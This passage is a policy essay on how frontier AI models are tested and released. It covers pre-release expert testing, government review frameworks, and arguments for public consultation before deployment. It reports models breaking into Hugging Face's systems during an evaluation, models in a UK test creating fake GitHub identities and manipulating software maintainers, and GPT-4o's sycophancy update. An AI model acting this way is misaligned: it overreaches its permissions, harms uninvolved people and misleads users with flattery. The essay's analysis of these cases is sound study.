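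Learning from use has a good record in medicine. In 1998 American regulators approved RotaShield, a vaccine against a common stomach virus in infants. By July 1999 the national system for reporting side effects had received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in vaccinated babies. Health officials suspended use of the vaccine, further studies confirmed the link, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. The obstruction was too rare for the pre-approval trials to establish the risk.

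That system had advantages that an AI version might lack. Doctors knew which babies had received the vaccine, and an obstructed bowel is easy to recognise. A loan applicant may not know that an algorithm was involved, and someone whom a chatbot is slowly isolating may feel that it is helping. Dai and colleagues describe a study of posts on a ChatGPT forum, which found that reports of using ChatGPT for therapy or companionship increased substantially after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Someone watching the forum could have spotted the trend almost as it happened, but the posts can't show how common such use was or whether the new model caused the increase.

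Who may send a report also matters. Dai and colleagues' general definition covers users' loved ones as well as users, but their speculative example for ChatGPT includes only users, with OpenAI as the administrator. Under that version, the scammed pensioner still could not send a report. An outside administrator that accepts reports from anyone would help her more, though it would need some power over the developer to get anything changed. Dai and colleagues knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

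### What a developer can't take back

A company that runs a model on its own computers can change it overnight. It can no longer do so once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, because anyone with a copy can run or modify the model. OpenAI could not have recalled GPT-2 after November 2019, just as Lotus could not have removed a name from discs it had already sold. Chatham House argues for open models because outsiders can examine them for bias and security problems, and because closed ones concentrate control in a few companies. But if outsiders find a serious fault in an open model, it is much harder to correct.

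Even with a closed model, a correction mainly prevents future harm. OpenAI could stop Sora from making new clips of Martin Luther King Jr., but it couldn't delete copies people had saved elsewhere. A bank may refund a scam victim, but nobody can reverse a death or retrieve a pathogen that someone has made with a model's help and released.

Some changes become harder to reverse the longer people use a product. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, when GPT-4o had been out for only fifteen months. Users who had grown attached to the older model protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

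Altman told Politico that the world should accept "bounded risks" that people understand, but not catastrophic ones. OpenAI's safety statement says it may limit some future models to trusted users, or release only tools that a model has made and not the model itself. This exception to early release is sensible, but it concedes part of the argument, because someone has to decide whether a new model's risks are bounded before OpenAI has the experience it expects to gain from release.

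Feedback from release also comes too late to prevent harm that a model does during testing. During a security evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face was not using the models, and no public feedback could have warned it.

The case for small steps weakens if the steps get bigger. Altman and Pachocki expect AI systems that do AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years, and think these systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. A much more capable model could then arrive before people had learned much from the last one. Partly for this reason, Altman and Pachocki want an international organisation that could help slow frontier development when safety work falls behind.

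## The case for testing by selected experts and officials

A developer or government can pick people who understand a model's risks to judge them before the public can use it. Security engineers, biologists or intelligence officers try the model in private, and the developer fixes the problems they find. Everyone else gets the model later or gets a more restricted version.

Supporters of this approach point out that some capabilities can do great harm as soon as they are widely available. If a model might give working instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, its developer should find out before releasing it. Judging the danger also takes training. Most people couldn't tell whether the instructions would work, so they might miss a real threat or raise a false alarm.

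Supporters also make an argument from computer security, that defenders should get a head start. An attacker can exploit a software flaw within hours of finding it, but a defender has to write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else and install it on every affected machine, which can take months. If everyone gets access at once to a model that is good at finding flaws, attackers gain more at first.

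A head start helps defenders only if they can use the time. Engineers can repair software before a model comes out, but most pathogens have no equivalent of a software patch, so for biology the argument mostly supports withholding a capability.

### GPT-4 and the first government agreements

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, more than 50 outside experts, in fields from chemistry to disinformation, tried to get it to do harmful things. OpenAI noted in the GPT-4 system card that taking part did not mean endorsing the company's deployment plans.

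OpenAI also asked a separate group of forecasters how the timing and publicity of the launch might affect the race between AI companies. They predicted that delaying the launch another six months would ease the race. This was closer to consultation in the strict sense, although the group was small and OpenAI had chosen it.

Governments began testing soon afterwards. Britain set up an AI safety institute in November 2023, and in August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give its American counterpart access to major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary and gave the institute no power to stop a launch. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the testing or include all the frontier companies. The James Madison Institute reports that many of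 the other leading labs have since made their models available for testing too.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic tried the head-start idea on a large scale with Claude Mythos Preview. A draft announcement had already leaked through a misconfigured website. In it, Anthropic predicted a wave of models that could exploit flaws "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders", as quoted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

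Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model first to a small group of launch partners. The twelve partners it lists are Anthropic itself, the Linux Foundation (a non-profit that supports open-source software) and ten other companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

The partners used the model to look for flaws to fix in their own code and in open-source code that many other programs depend on. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry. It also set aside $4 million for open-source security organisations. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and they would have to deal with many of the reports of flaws.

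The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then extended the project to about 150 more organisations, and a week later it released Fable 5 to the public. The first partners therefore had a head start of about two months, and the new ones had only days.

The number of flaws is good evidence that defenders had a lot of work to do. It doesn't show how much safer they were by June, because a flaw remains dangerous until someone has written a fix and users have installed it. Two months may be enough for a company that updates its customers' software automatically, but probably not for a hospital with old equipment that staff are afraid to restart.

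### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI planned to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it released only a limited preview that day. About 20 partners got Sol, the most powerful version, and the government had approved each of them by name, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI's own accounts differ on how much control officials had. In its public statement, the company wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, but Altman told staff that the government was "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*).

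OpenAI complied but said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. It accepted the restriction as a short-term step and the best route to wider release. The government approved a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model the next day.

OpenAI had a point about defenders, because a list of 20 may give officials time to examine a model but leaves out most of the people who could use it to make repairs. Project Glasswing began with roughly 50 organisations because so many programs needed checking. PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, calling the way officials were deciding an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

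### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed an executive order on the subject, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June, a week before Fable 5 came out. The order is narrower than much of the commentary suggests.

The order applies to "covered frontier models", which it defines only by their ability to attack or defend computer systems. Officials must develop classified tests of that ability and set a threshold. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, decides which models exceed the threshold. A model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify.

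Under the order, a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". News reports often describe this as 30 days before public release, but the public might get the model much later than those partners do.

Developers and officials "collaborate" to select the trusted partners. The order says early access should promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but it doesn't set criteria for choosing between applicants. A separate provision directs officials to help bodies such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including these models where appropriate. The order doesn't provide for public consultation.

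A developer doesn't have to take part in any of this, and the order expressly rules out using the section to create mandatory licensing. The order doesn't specify what happens if the government finds a serious danger and the company still wants to release the model.

Lawyers and policy analysts disagreed about what would follow. Just Security argued that courts would quickly block any attempt to require permits without a law to support it. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that companies could come to feel obliged to follow the voluntary steps. The Congressional Research Service worried that the scheme might be too weak, since developers could decline to take part or the review could be too short to find the risks.

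Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Just Security may well have been right that the order gave the government no power to license models, but export controls gave officials another way to stop a release.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they finished it in early August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the White House would not describe its contents. On 4 August officials discussed it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the officials had no plans to publish it.

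Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people familiar with the discussions. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but that officials hadn't clearly defined either condition. Officials want models that are nearly ready to launch, and a group from across the administration will review them.

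During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment and the developer's employees have limited access to it. If the reports are accurate, this would partly control internal deployment, which earlier proposals for regulating AI often overlooked.

The framework appears to leave out open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, since developers can't recall these models once released. One practical reason for it may be that many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and their developers are unlikely to send them to the NSA.

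The technology policy analyst Adam Conner describes the result as de facto licensing. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in Lawfare, that the framework was still unpublished. Outsiders didn't know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters to Britain because its institute tests American models.

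Conner set out the argument in more detail in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No single step amounted to licensing, he wrote, but officials had shown Anthropic's competitors what could happen to a company that didn't cooperate. OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks after the export controls. To illustrate the danger, Conner gave the hypothetical example of an administration that secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuses the Democratic National Committee.

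The left-leaning Center for American Progress uses the term "de facto licensing", and so do critics on the right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) applied it to the scheme in June. Adam Thierer, an advocate of permissionless innovation, used almost the same words in August.

"Licensing" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, but it may be too strong for the framework, whose terms few people have seen. Conner also accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model and the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to create that power by law, with mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court.

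The framework was still secret at the start of November. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes how a non-profit sued for the text, the list of participating companies and the legal basis. The government soon handed over 132 pages with nearly everything of interest blacked out, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement in September. The White House's cyber office later declined to produce key documents anyway, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports.

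### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers often start when a model is almost finished and the developer has planned its launch. They would have more influence if they started earlier, while the developer could still change the training.

On 12 September Altman promised independent evaluators desks, badges and laptops at OpenAI, along with the right to publish what they found. The company's announcement ten days later that outside groups would be able to assess models during training was much vaguer, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*. OpenAI was talking to METR and Redwood Research, which had investigated its models' break-in at Hugging Face, but it didn't name a partner, give a start date or set terms for access. It said only that it might bring evaluators into its offices for the most sensitive work.

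Nobody can tell how independent the evaluators will be without knowing the terms of their access. Evaluators can do little if they can't see the test results, and a right to publish means less if the company can first remove whatever it considers confidential.

Anthropic had named the consulting firm Accenture as its evaluator the week before. It will pay Accenture at least $1 billion over five years, and Accenture is also a major customer for Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic acknowledged that the money for evaluation should come from a pooled fund or from governments, but said neither source existed yet. Until one does, Accenture has a strong financial reason to stay on good terms with the company it is evaluating.

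### What the law requires

The main laws on frontier AI developers require them to publish information, report incidents or undergo outside checks, but none requires them to consult the public before deploying a model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to release a report with each new model. The report must describe how far outside evaluators were involved, but developers don't have to involve any. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and members of the public can report them too. The public reporting channel is close to the one Dai and colleagues propose, but it is for grave events such as deaths or a loss of control over a model, so most scams or unfair loan refusals would not qualify.

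New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require such audits. Auditors can check whether a company keeps its commitments, but audits don't give the people affected a say in what those commitments are.

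Since August 2025, Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to assess and reduce those risks, test the models adversarially and report serious incidents. Developers can show they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice.

The code of practice has stronger requirements for testing by selected experts than for consulting the public. Signatories must normally have qualified independent evaluators examine a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have looked for evaluators and found none. Community consultations are optional. The code lists them as one way to gather information about risks, and a developer can choose other methods from the list.

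The public had some influence on these rules. Elected legislators passed the state laws, and hundreds of people from companies, universities and civil society groups helped draft the European code. But a company can obey all these rules and still launch a model without asking outsiders whether it should.

### Who gets early access

Early access is also worth money. Two of the launch partners in Project Glasswing, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and for two months they could use a model that most of their competitors couldn't. JPMorganChase could check its software before most smaller banks. Anthropic benefited too, because its $100 million in credits introduced some of the world's largest technology companies to its new model.

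Smaller AI companies have a related complaint about the government's framework. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) notes that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Nolan found that smaller labs worried customers would prefer "government-approved" models from large companies. Smaller labs might also benefit from being left out, since they can release a model without waiting for a review.

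Anthropic could reply that these firms were the right ones to ask, even if they benefited. Apple is best placed to fix a flaw in the iPhone, and the fix protects every iPhone owner. A lottery for early access would be fairer to competitors, but it would leave more people exposed. Similarly, one fix to open-source code can protect thousands of products whose makers never had access to the model.

This is a good reason to let Apple use the model to find flaws in its own software, but it doesn't justify letting partners use early access to develop products their competitors can't match. A developer could restrict early use to finding and fixing flaws, and publish its list of partners with the reason for including each. Anthropic published the names of its launch partners, but the government's list is secret.

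### Who sets the questions

Whoever chooses the testers strongly influences what they look for. OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 system card that its red-teamers tended to have advanced degrees or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that this had probably affected how they probed the model and interpreted its risks.

The NSA is a more extreme case. It is very good at finding software flaws, but it also exploits them to spy on foreign governments, so it may not always want everyone to have the tools to fix them. Its tests will also miss problems outside computer security, such as that a model could put translators out of work or give bad medical advice.

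Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who is co-sponsoring a bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency in charge of testing, where people can see and question its work. That could reduce the conflict of interest at the NSA and allow other risks to be examined. The agency would still need to keep some tests secret, because a published list of the most dangerous requests would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass.

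Officials can keep such tests secret without hiding the whole procedure. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing a simple measure of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the review applies to them. In *Closed-door AI framework leaves public in the dark*, Rocco quotes the head of an AI policy group, who argues that rules can restrain companies only if outsiders know them.

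Defenders of expert testing can argue that its narrow scope is an advantage. In 30 days, specialists can find out whether a model can break into a power company's network, but no one can find out what it will do to schools over the next ten years. On this view, the government should deal with the urgent danger first and leave the broader questions to legislators, who have more time and an electoral mandate.

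That division of labour works if the broader questions reach legislators before the model is in general use. With GPT-5.6, legislators would have had 13 days to consider them between the limited preview and the public launch.

Private testing can also harm people outside the test. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, ran cybersecurity evaluations of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It deliberately gave the models internet access and turned off important safeguards. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. They created fake identities on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and tried to manipulate people who maintained real software. The institute had expertise and official backing, but those maintainers didn't know they were part of a test.

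## The case for giving affected people a say before deployment

Nobody represented those software maintainers when the British institute planned its tests. Expert testing can't fix that, because it can show whether a system is dangerous but can't determine who should decide whether to accept the danger. People who want the public to have a say before deployment appeal to risk, representation or legitimacy, and each argument calls for a different kind of public involvement.

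### Risk

The argument from risk goes as follows:

1. Anyone who imposes a serious risk on others needs their agreement, or permission from a procedure that treats them fairly.
2. Deploying some AI systems imposes serious risks on people who have not agreed to them.
3. A developer's own decision isn't a fair procedure, because the developer gains from the launch while others bear much of the risk.
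4. So before deploying such a system, the developer should get those people's agreement or submit the decision to a fair procedure.

The first premise has to be limited to serious risks. Every driver puts pedestrians in some danger, and if each pedestrian had a veto, nobody could drive. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving meets this test for most pedestrians, since ambulances and groceries reach them by road. Deploying AI may well fail it for someone who rarely uses AI and loses her savings to a scammer who does.

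The conclusion is weaker than it looks, because a procedure can be fair without consulting anyone directly. It might be enough for an elected legislature to set safety rules for AI.

### Representation

The political theorist Langdon Winner demanded "no innovation without representation", adapting the American colonists' slogan about taxes. In the essay *Artifact/Ideas and Political Culture*, he argued that groups likely to be affected by a technology should be represented early, while people are still defining what it will be. His reasoning can be put like this:

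1. The design of a technology can shape how people live and work as much as a law does.
2. People are entitled to representation when others make rules that they will have to live under.
3. Once a technology is finished, most of its design is expensive to change.
4. So affected groups should be represented while the design is still open.

The argument for consulting affected people applies to a technology's design as well as the decision to launch it. Translators consulted at the design stage could ask for a tool that prepares drafts and leaves the final wording to them. If they first see the system when it is finished, they can only ask the company to delay or drop it.

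In the 1970s, the Canadian judge Thomas Berger held hearings in more than 30 northern communities about a proposed gas pipeline. Radio stations covered the hearings in Indigenous languages. Because construction hadn't started, witnesses could question both the route and whether to build the pipeline at all. Berger recommended a ten-year delay in the Mackenzie Valley so that the government could settle land claims first.

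Winner's argument applies better to a pipeline than to a general-purpose AI model. Developers train such a model without a list of the jobs it will do, so there may be no moment when anyone decides how it will affect translators.

### Legitimacy

A company can make a safe, useful product and still face the question of who gave it the right to set the rules. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, separates this question from alignment, the technical work of getting AI systems to pursue the right goals safely. Abiri thinks even a perfectly benevolent AI could run into a crisis of legitimacy. The argument is roughly this:

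1. Power over the public needs an authority that the public recognises.
2. AI companies exercise such power when they write the rules for what their models will say, refuse and recommend.
3. Neither good results nor good internal procedures can supply that authority.
4. So the rules for AI systems with large public effects should come from institutions that people already accept as speaking for them.

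Abiri's main evidence comes from social media, which made it much easier to publish and organise. People still objected to a few companies deciding who gets heard. Meta responded with its Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews decisions about posts and publishes its reasons. Abiri accepts that such a board can make decisions less arbitrary, but says it doesn't justify Meta having the power in the first place. The same objection applies to Claude's constitution, however good it is, because Anthropic wrote it.

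Abiri proposes that a public body adopt such a constitution, publish its reasons and revise it through public procedures. Representative lay panels could help write it, and the body would have to accept their recommendations or explain why it didn't.

One difficulty is that Abiri counts a power as legitimate if those subject to it widely believe it is exercised rightfully. People can believe that without having had any say. Abiri cites research in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that putting a policy into legal form made it seem more legitimate, even when the policy was online censorship. Fair and respectful treatment had a larger effect. A company might therefore win acceptance with impressive documents, and Abiri warns against "ceremonies of consultation without voice". The argument needs a moral premise, like the ones about risk and representation, to show that people are owed a real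 say whatever they believe.

### Who counts as affected

All three arguments require a way to identify who should be heard. A common answer is the all-affected principle, under which everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.

In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argued that the principle of giving everyone affected by a decision a say in it is circular. Who is affected depends on what the group decides, but what it decides depends on who belongs to it. If a panel blocks a translation system, customers lose a cheap service, but if it approves the system, translators may lose work. Goodin concluded that the principle must cover everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which would give nearly everyone a say in nearly every decision.

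This is close to a literal description of a general-purpose AI system, although it sounds absurd for most decisions. People in most countries may use the same model, compete with it for work or receive messages it wrote.

Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people should have influence over a decision in proportion to their stake in it. In a decision about translation software, a professional translator would then have more say than a tourist who wants to read a menu. But somebody has to estimate the stakes before deployment, when the effects are least clear.

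Another response is to draw a random sample of the whole population. If everyone is affected, organisers don't need to look for a particular community to consult. But a small sample can miss the people with the most to lose. If a system would ruin the livelihood of one person in a thousand, a random panel of 100 has about a 90% chance of including none of them. Organisers could reserve seats for such people, but would first have to identify them.

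### Consultation in emergency medicine

A patient in cardiac arrest can't agree to try an experimental treatment, and doctors may have only minutes to act. Since 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration has allowed some trials to enrol such patients without consent, provided the researchers consult the community first.

The eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* sets strict conditions for doing research without consent. The patients' lives must be in danger, and existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory. The trial must offer those patients a prospect of direct benefit, and it must be impracticable to do the research with consent.

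The decision belongs to an institutional review board, an ethics committee that approves research on people, and a doctor who isn't involved in the trial must agree. FDA's *Exception from Informed Consent Requirements for Emergency Research* (2011) explains the procedure, which usually runs as follows:

1. The researchers write a plan for consulting people, and the board reviews it.
2. They consult both the community where the trial will take place and the people most likely to end up in it. For a trial on traumatic injuries, that could include teenage boys, who have more car accidents, and their parents.
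3. The board considers what people said, then approves the trial, requires changes or rejects it.
4. Before starting, the researchers publicise the trial's risks and expected benefits. They publish the results afterwards.
5. When a patient arrives, they try to reach a legal representative who can consent. Failing that, they try to give a relative the chance to object.

*Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* (Lewis, Israel and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers consulted people about a recent trial of two common sedatives, ketamine and etomidate. Staff surveyed 789 patients and relatives in hospital waiting rooms, and held nine town halls and nine small sessions with paid participants who had experience of critical illness. About 92% of those surveyed either agreed with running the trial without consent or were indifferent. The small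 sessions led the researchers to rewrite documents for patients and change how they trained staff to approach families. The paper doesn't report any change to the comparison itself, though it carried little added risk because doctors already used both drugs.

### Whether a community can refuse

Residents have no formal veto over these trials. The FDA says that consultation is not "community consent", and a board may approve a trial that part of the community opposes. The board should then record the objection and its reasons for going ahead.

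But the board can also act on the objection by excluding a group that doesn't want to take part, such as a religious sect, or by keeping the trial out of a community that objects strongly. If it rejects a trial, it must give its reasons in writing. The sponsor must pass those reasons to the FDA and to other boards considering the same trial or a very similar one, so a refusal in one city can influence the decision in another.

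American Indian and Alaska Native tribal governments are in a stronger position because the 1996 rule preserved any authority they already had to approve research on their land, which lets them refuse it. Individuals elsewhere may be able to wear a bracelet to refuse enrolment, but the FDA doesn't require researchers to offer one.

When the FDA was writing the rule, the Indian Health Service, a federal agency, argued that waiving consent is fair only where few people would refuse if asked, and that researchers should consider going elsewhere if a community doesn't want them. The FDA agreed in *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II 61 FR 51498* (1996) that waiving consent would be unethical where people would refuse it, and relied on consultation to identify those situations.

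### What the surveys found

In *Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials*, Feldman, Hey and colleagues (2019) collected surveys of 42,448 people about 27 trials and found that the answers depended heavily on the question.

| What people were asked to accept | Share who approved |
|---|---|
| The trial taking place in their community | 86.5% |
| Being enrolled in it themselves | 73.0% |
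| A family member being enrolled | 68.6% |
| Research without consent in principle | 58.4% |

The gaps are approximate because not everyone answered every question and the wording varied between trials. Still, a company could easily mistake people's acceptance of one project for agreement that it has the right to proceed without asking them.

The surveys also under-represented the people most likely to be enrolled. Black people made up 16.7% of American respondents but 29.3% of patients of known race at American sites. Men made up 42.9% of respondents but 65.6% of patients. Groups with more Black or male respondents tended to be less favourable, so surveys whose respondents matched the patients would probably have shown lower approval. The FDA has never specified what level of approval is sufficient.

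Publicity doesn't guarantee that people understand what is planned. *Interactive Media-Based Approach for an Exception From Informed Consent Trial* reports that the main page of a typical hospital's website for a trauma trial had 2,936 views, while the page explaining the waiver of consent had nine. Of the 17,206 people who returned surveys, 60.6% said they would want to be in the trial if badly injured, 15.2% said they would not, and 21.1% didn't know.

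An AI company could say that it can't get everyone's consent either, but under the emergency rule that would be only one of several conditions. The company would also have to show that the people at risk stood to benefit directly, and a board would decide after hearing from them. The hardest part to copy would be defining the community to consult. A trial enrols a limited number of patients at named hospitals, yet *The ethical value of consulting community members in non-emergency trials* notes that researchers still struggle to define the community, partly because so many people could have an emergency.

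### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known demand for public agreement on AI is stronger than anything in the emergency rule. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Superintelligence here means AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence "safely and controllably".

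According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from the left and right. Since both conditions must hold, the public could refuse a system that scientists had judged safe. This amounts to requiring the public's consent to development, which comes well before deployment.

The statement doesn't define buy-in, which could mean a majority in a poll, a referendum or a vote in parliament. It also doesn't specify which countries would have to agree. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, says that superintelligence "sorely lacks" public support. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that in the institute's own poll, 64% agreed with its position and 5% favoured the status quo. Some of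 the 64% may have cared only about safety and had no view on whether the public should decide.

### Wanting AI to slow down and wanting a say

In other polls, too, most Americans say AI is advancing too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 63% said this, 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow. In a YouGov (2026) poll that ended on 1 June, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents said the pace was too fast. In an earlier YouGov poll, from 9–11 May, 71% of all respondents said it was too fast and 2% said it was too slow.

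None of these figures measures how many people want to be consulted. Someone who wants AI to slow down may be happy to leave the details to regulators, so a government could satisfy them without consulting the public. Someone else may insist on a public vote and then vote to speed up, perhaps because a relative has a disease that AI might help to cure. A fair consultation could therefore lead to a faster launch.

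The polls are evidence against a company's claim that the public is eager for its next model. They are weak evidence about any particular launch, because a person who dislikes the general pace of AI development may still want a better medical chatbot.

### Himmelreich's objections

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich accepts that the public should control AI through democratic institutions. But in *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), he raises five objections to the usual proposal for strengthening that control, which is to have more people take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment.

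He thinks the call is poorly justified because there is no real demand for legitimation. Carmakers don't hold a public vote on each new model, and few people think they should.

More participation would also be redundant because institutions already govern AI. A bank that uses an algorithm to refuse loans must obey the same discrimination law as a bank that uses clerks. Elected legislators wrote that law, and courts enforce it.

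Participation also takes a lot of time and money, which can cause injustice. People with free evenings and confidence in public speaking are more likely to attend, so a process meant to spread power may give more of it to people who already have plenty. Emergency research gives this objection some support. The sedative trial needed about 139 hours of staff time and $18,822 at each site. Organisers invited more than 200 local groups to its meetings, but only 156 people came to the town halls.

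Himmelreich's fourth objection is that participation is morally short-sighted, because people in a meeting may concentrate on the harms they can picture and overlook others, such as harms to foreigners or future generations. Lastly, he thinks participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to call for it. If an algorithm discriminates against a minority, a majority vote may not help, but a right that the minority can enforce in court might.

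His alternative is to make the agencies and officials who already take these decisions more democratic.

### Replies to Himmelreich

Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, defend the idea more broadly. They argue that eight common objections to democratizing AI seem plausible at first but are mistaken, though they allow that it may have real drawbacks. They also note that people disagree about what "democratizing AI" means. Altman's plan to give everyone access to powerful AI is democratic in one sense, but it gives nobody a say in what OpenAI releases.

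Himmelreich's claim of redundancy is fairly convincing for bank loans but much less so for the release of frontier models. The main American and European laws on frontier AI don't require developers to consult the public before a launch, and the US government has kept its framework for reviewing new models secret, so voters can't hold officials to it. Himmelreich could answer that the government should publish the framework and Congress should debate it, which would improve existing institutions without adding a lay panel.

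Abiri's work is a reply to the first objection. If AI companies set rules for what millions of people can see and say, they are closer to governing than to selling cars, and the demand for legitimation is justified. Abiri would require public authorship only for systems that substantially affect speech, opportunities or legal outcomes, and would accept publication and registration for the rest. Limiting the requirement this way would also reduce its cost.

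The two are closer than they seem, because Abiri also wants the rules to come from institutions that people already recognise, such as legislatures and regulators. Both face the problem that many Americans don't trust those institutions with AI. In an early 2026 Fox News poll, 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. These voters may not trust a lay panel more than the government, and such a panel may not be able to judge the technical risks.

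Emergency research suggests that regulators don't entirely have to choose between relying on institutions and involving the public. A federal agency wrote the rule, and the local board that applies it must find out what the community thinks before deciding. The unrepresentative surveys are a real weakness, but Feldman and colleagues propose a fairly easy fix, which is to give more weight to answers from the kinds of people most likely to be enrolled. An AI regulator could do the same if it had a reasonable idea of who a new system would affect most.

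## Whether outside testers find what developers miss

People deciding whether to launch a technology can only weigh the faults that someone has already found. The number of testers needed to find faults can be partly calculated.

Suppose a chatbot has a fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations. If the conversations are independent, N of them will reveal the fault at least once with probability

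1 − (1 − 0.00001)^N

If a fault occurs in one of every 100,000 conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 10% in 10,000 conversations, 63% in 100,000 and over 99.9% in a million. A hundred testers who each hold a hundred conversations will probably miss it. In the spring of 2025, ChatGPT had 500 million users a week. If each had held just one conversation, about 5,000 would have encountered the fault in the first week.

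The formula seems to favour large crowds because it assumes that testers find faults by chance. Experts look for faults deliberately. An expert who knows a method that triggers the fault once in 50 attempts has a 95% chance of finding it within 150 attempts.

The formula also holds only if everyone who encounters the fault recognises and reports it. If only one in ten does, the chance of getting at least one report from a million conversations falls to 63%. Some harms take months to develop, so no number of short conversations will reveal them.

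### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's second account of the problem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

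The company's automated tests generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their ratings and habits with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it.

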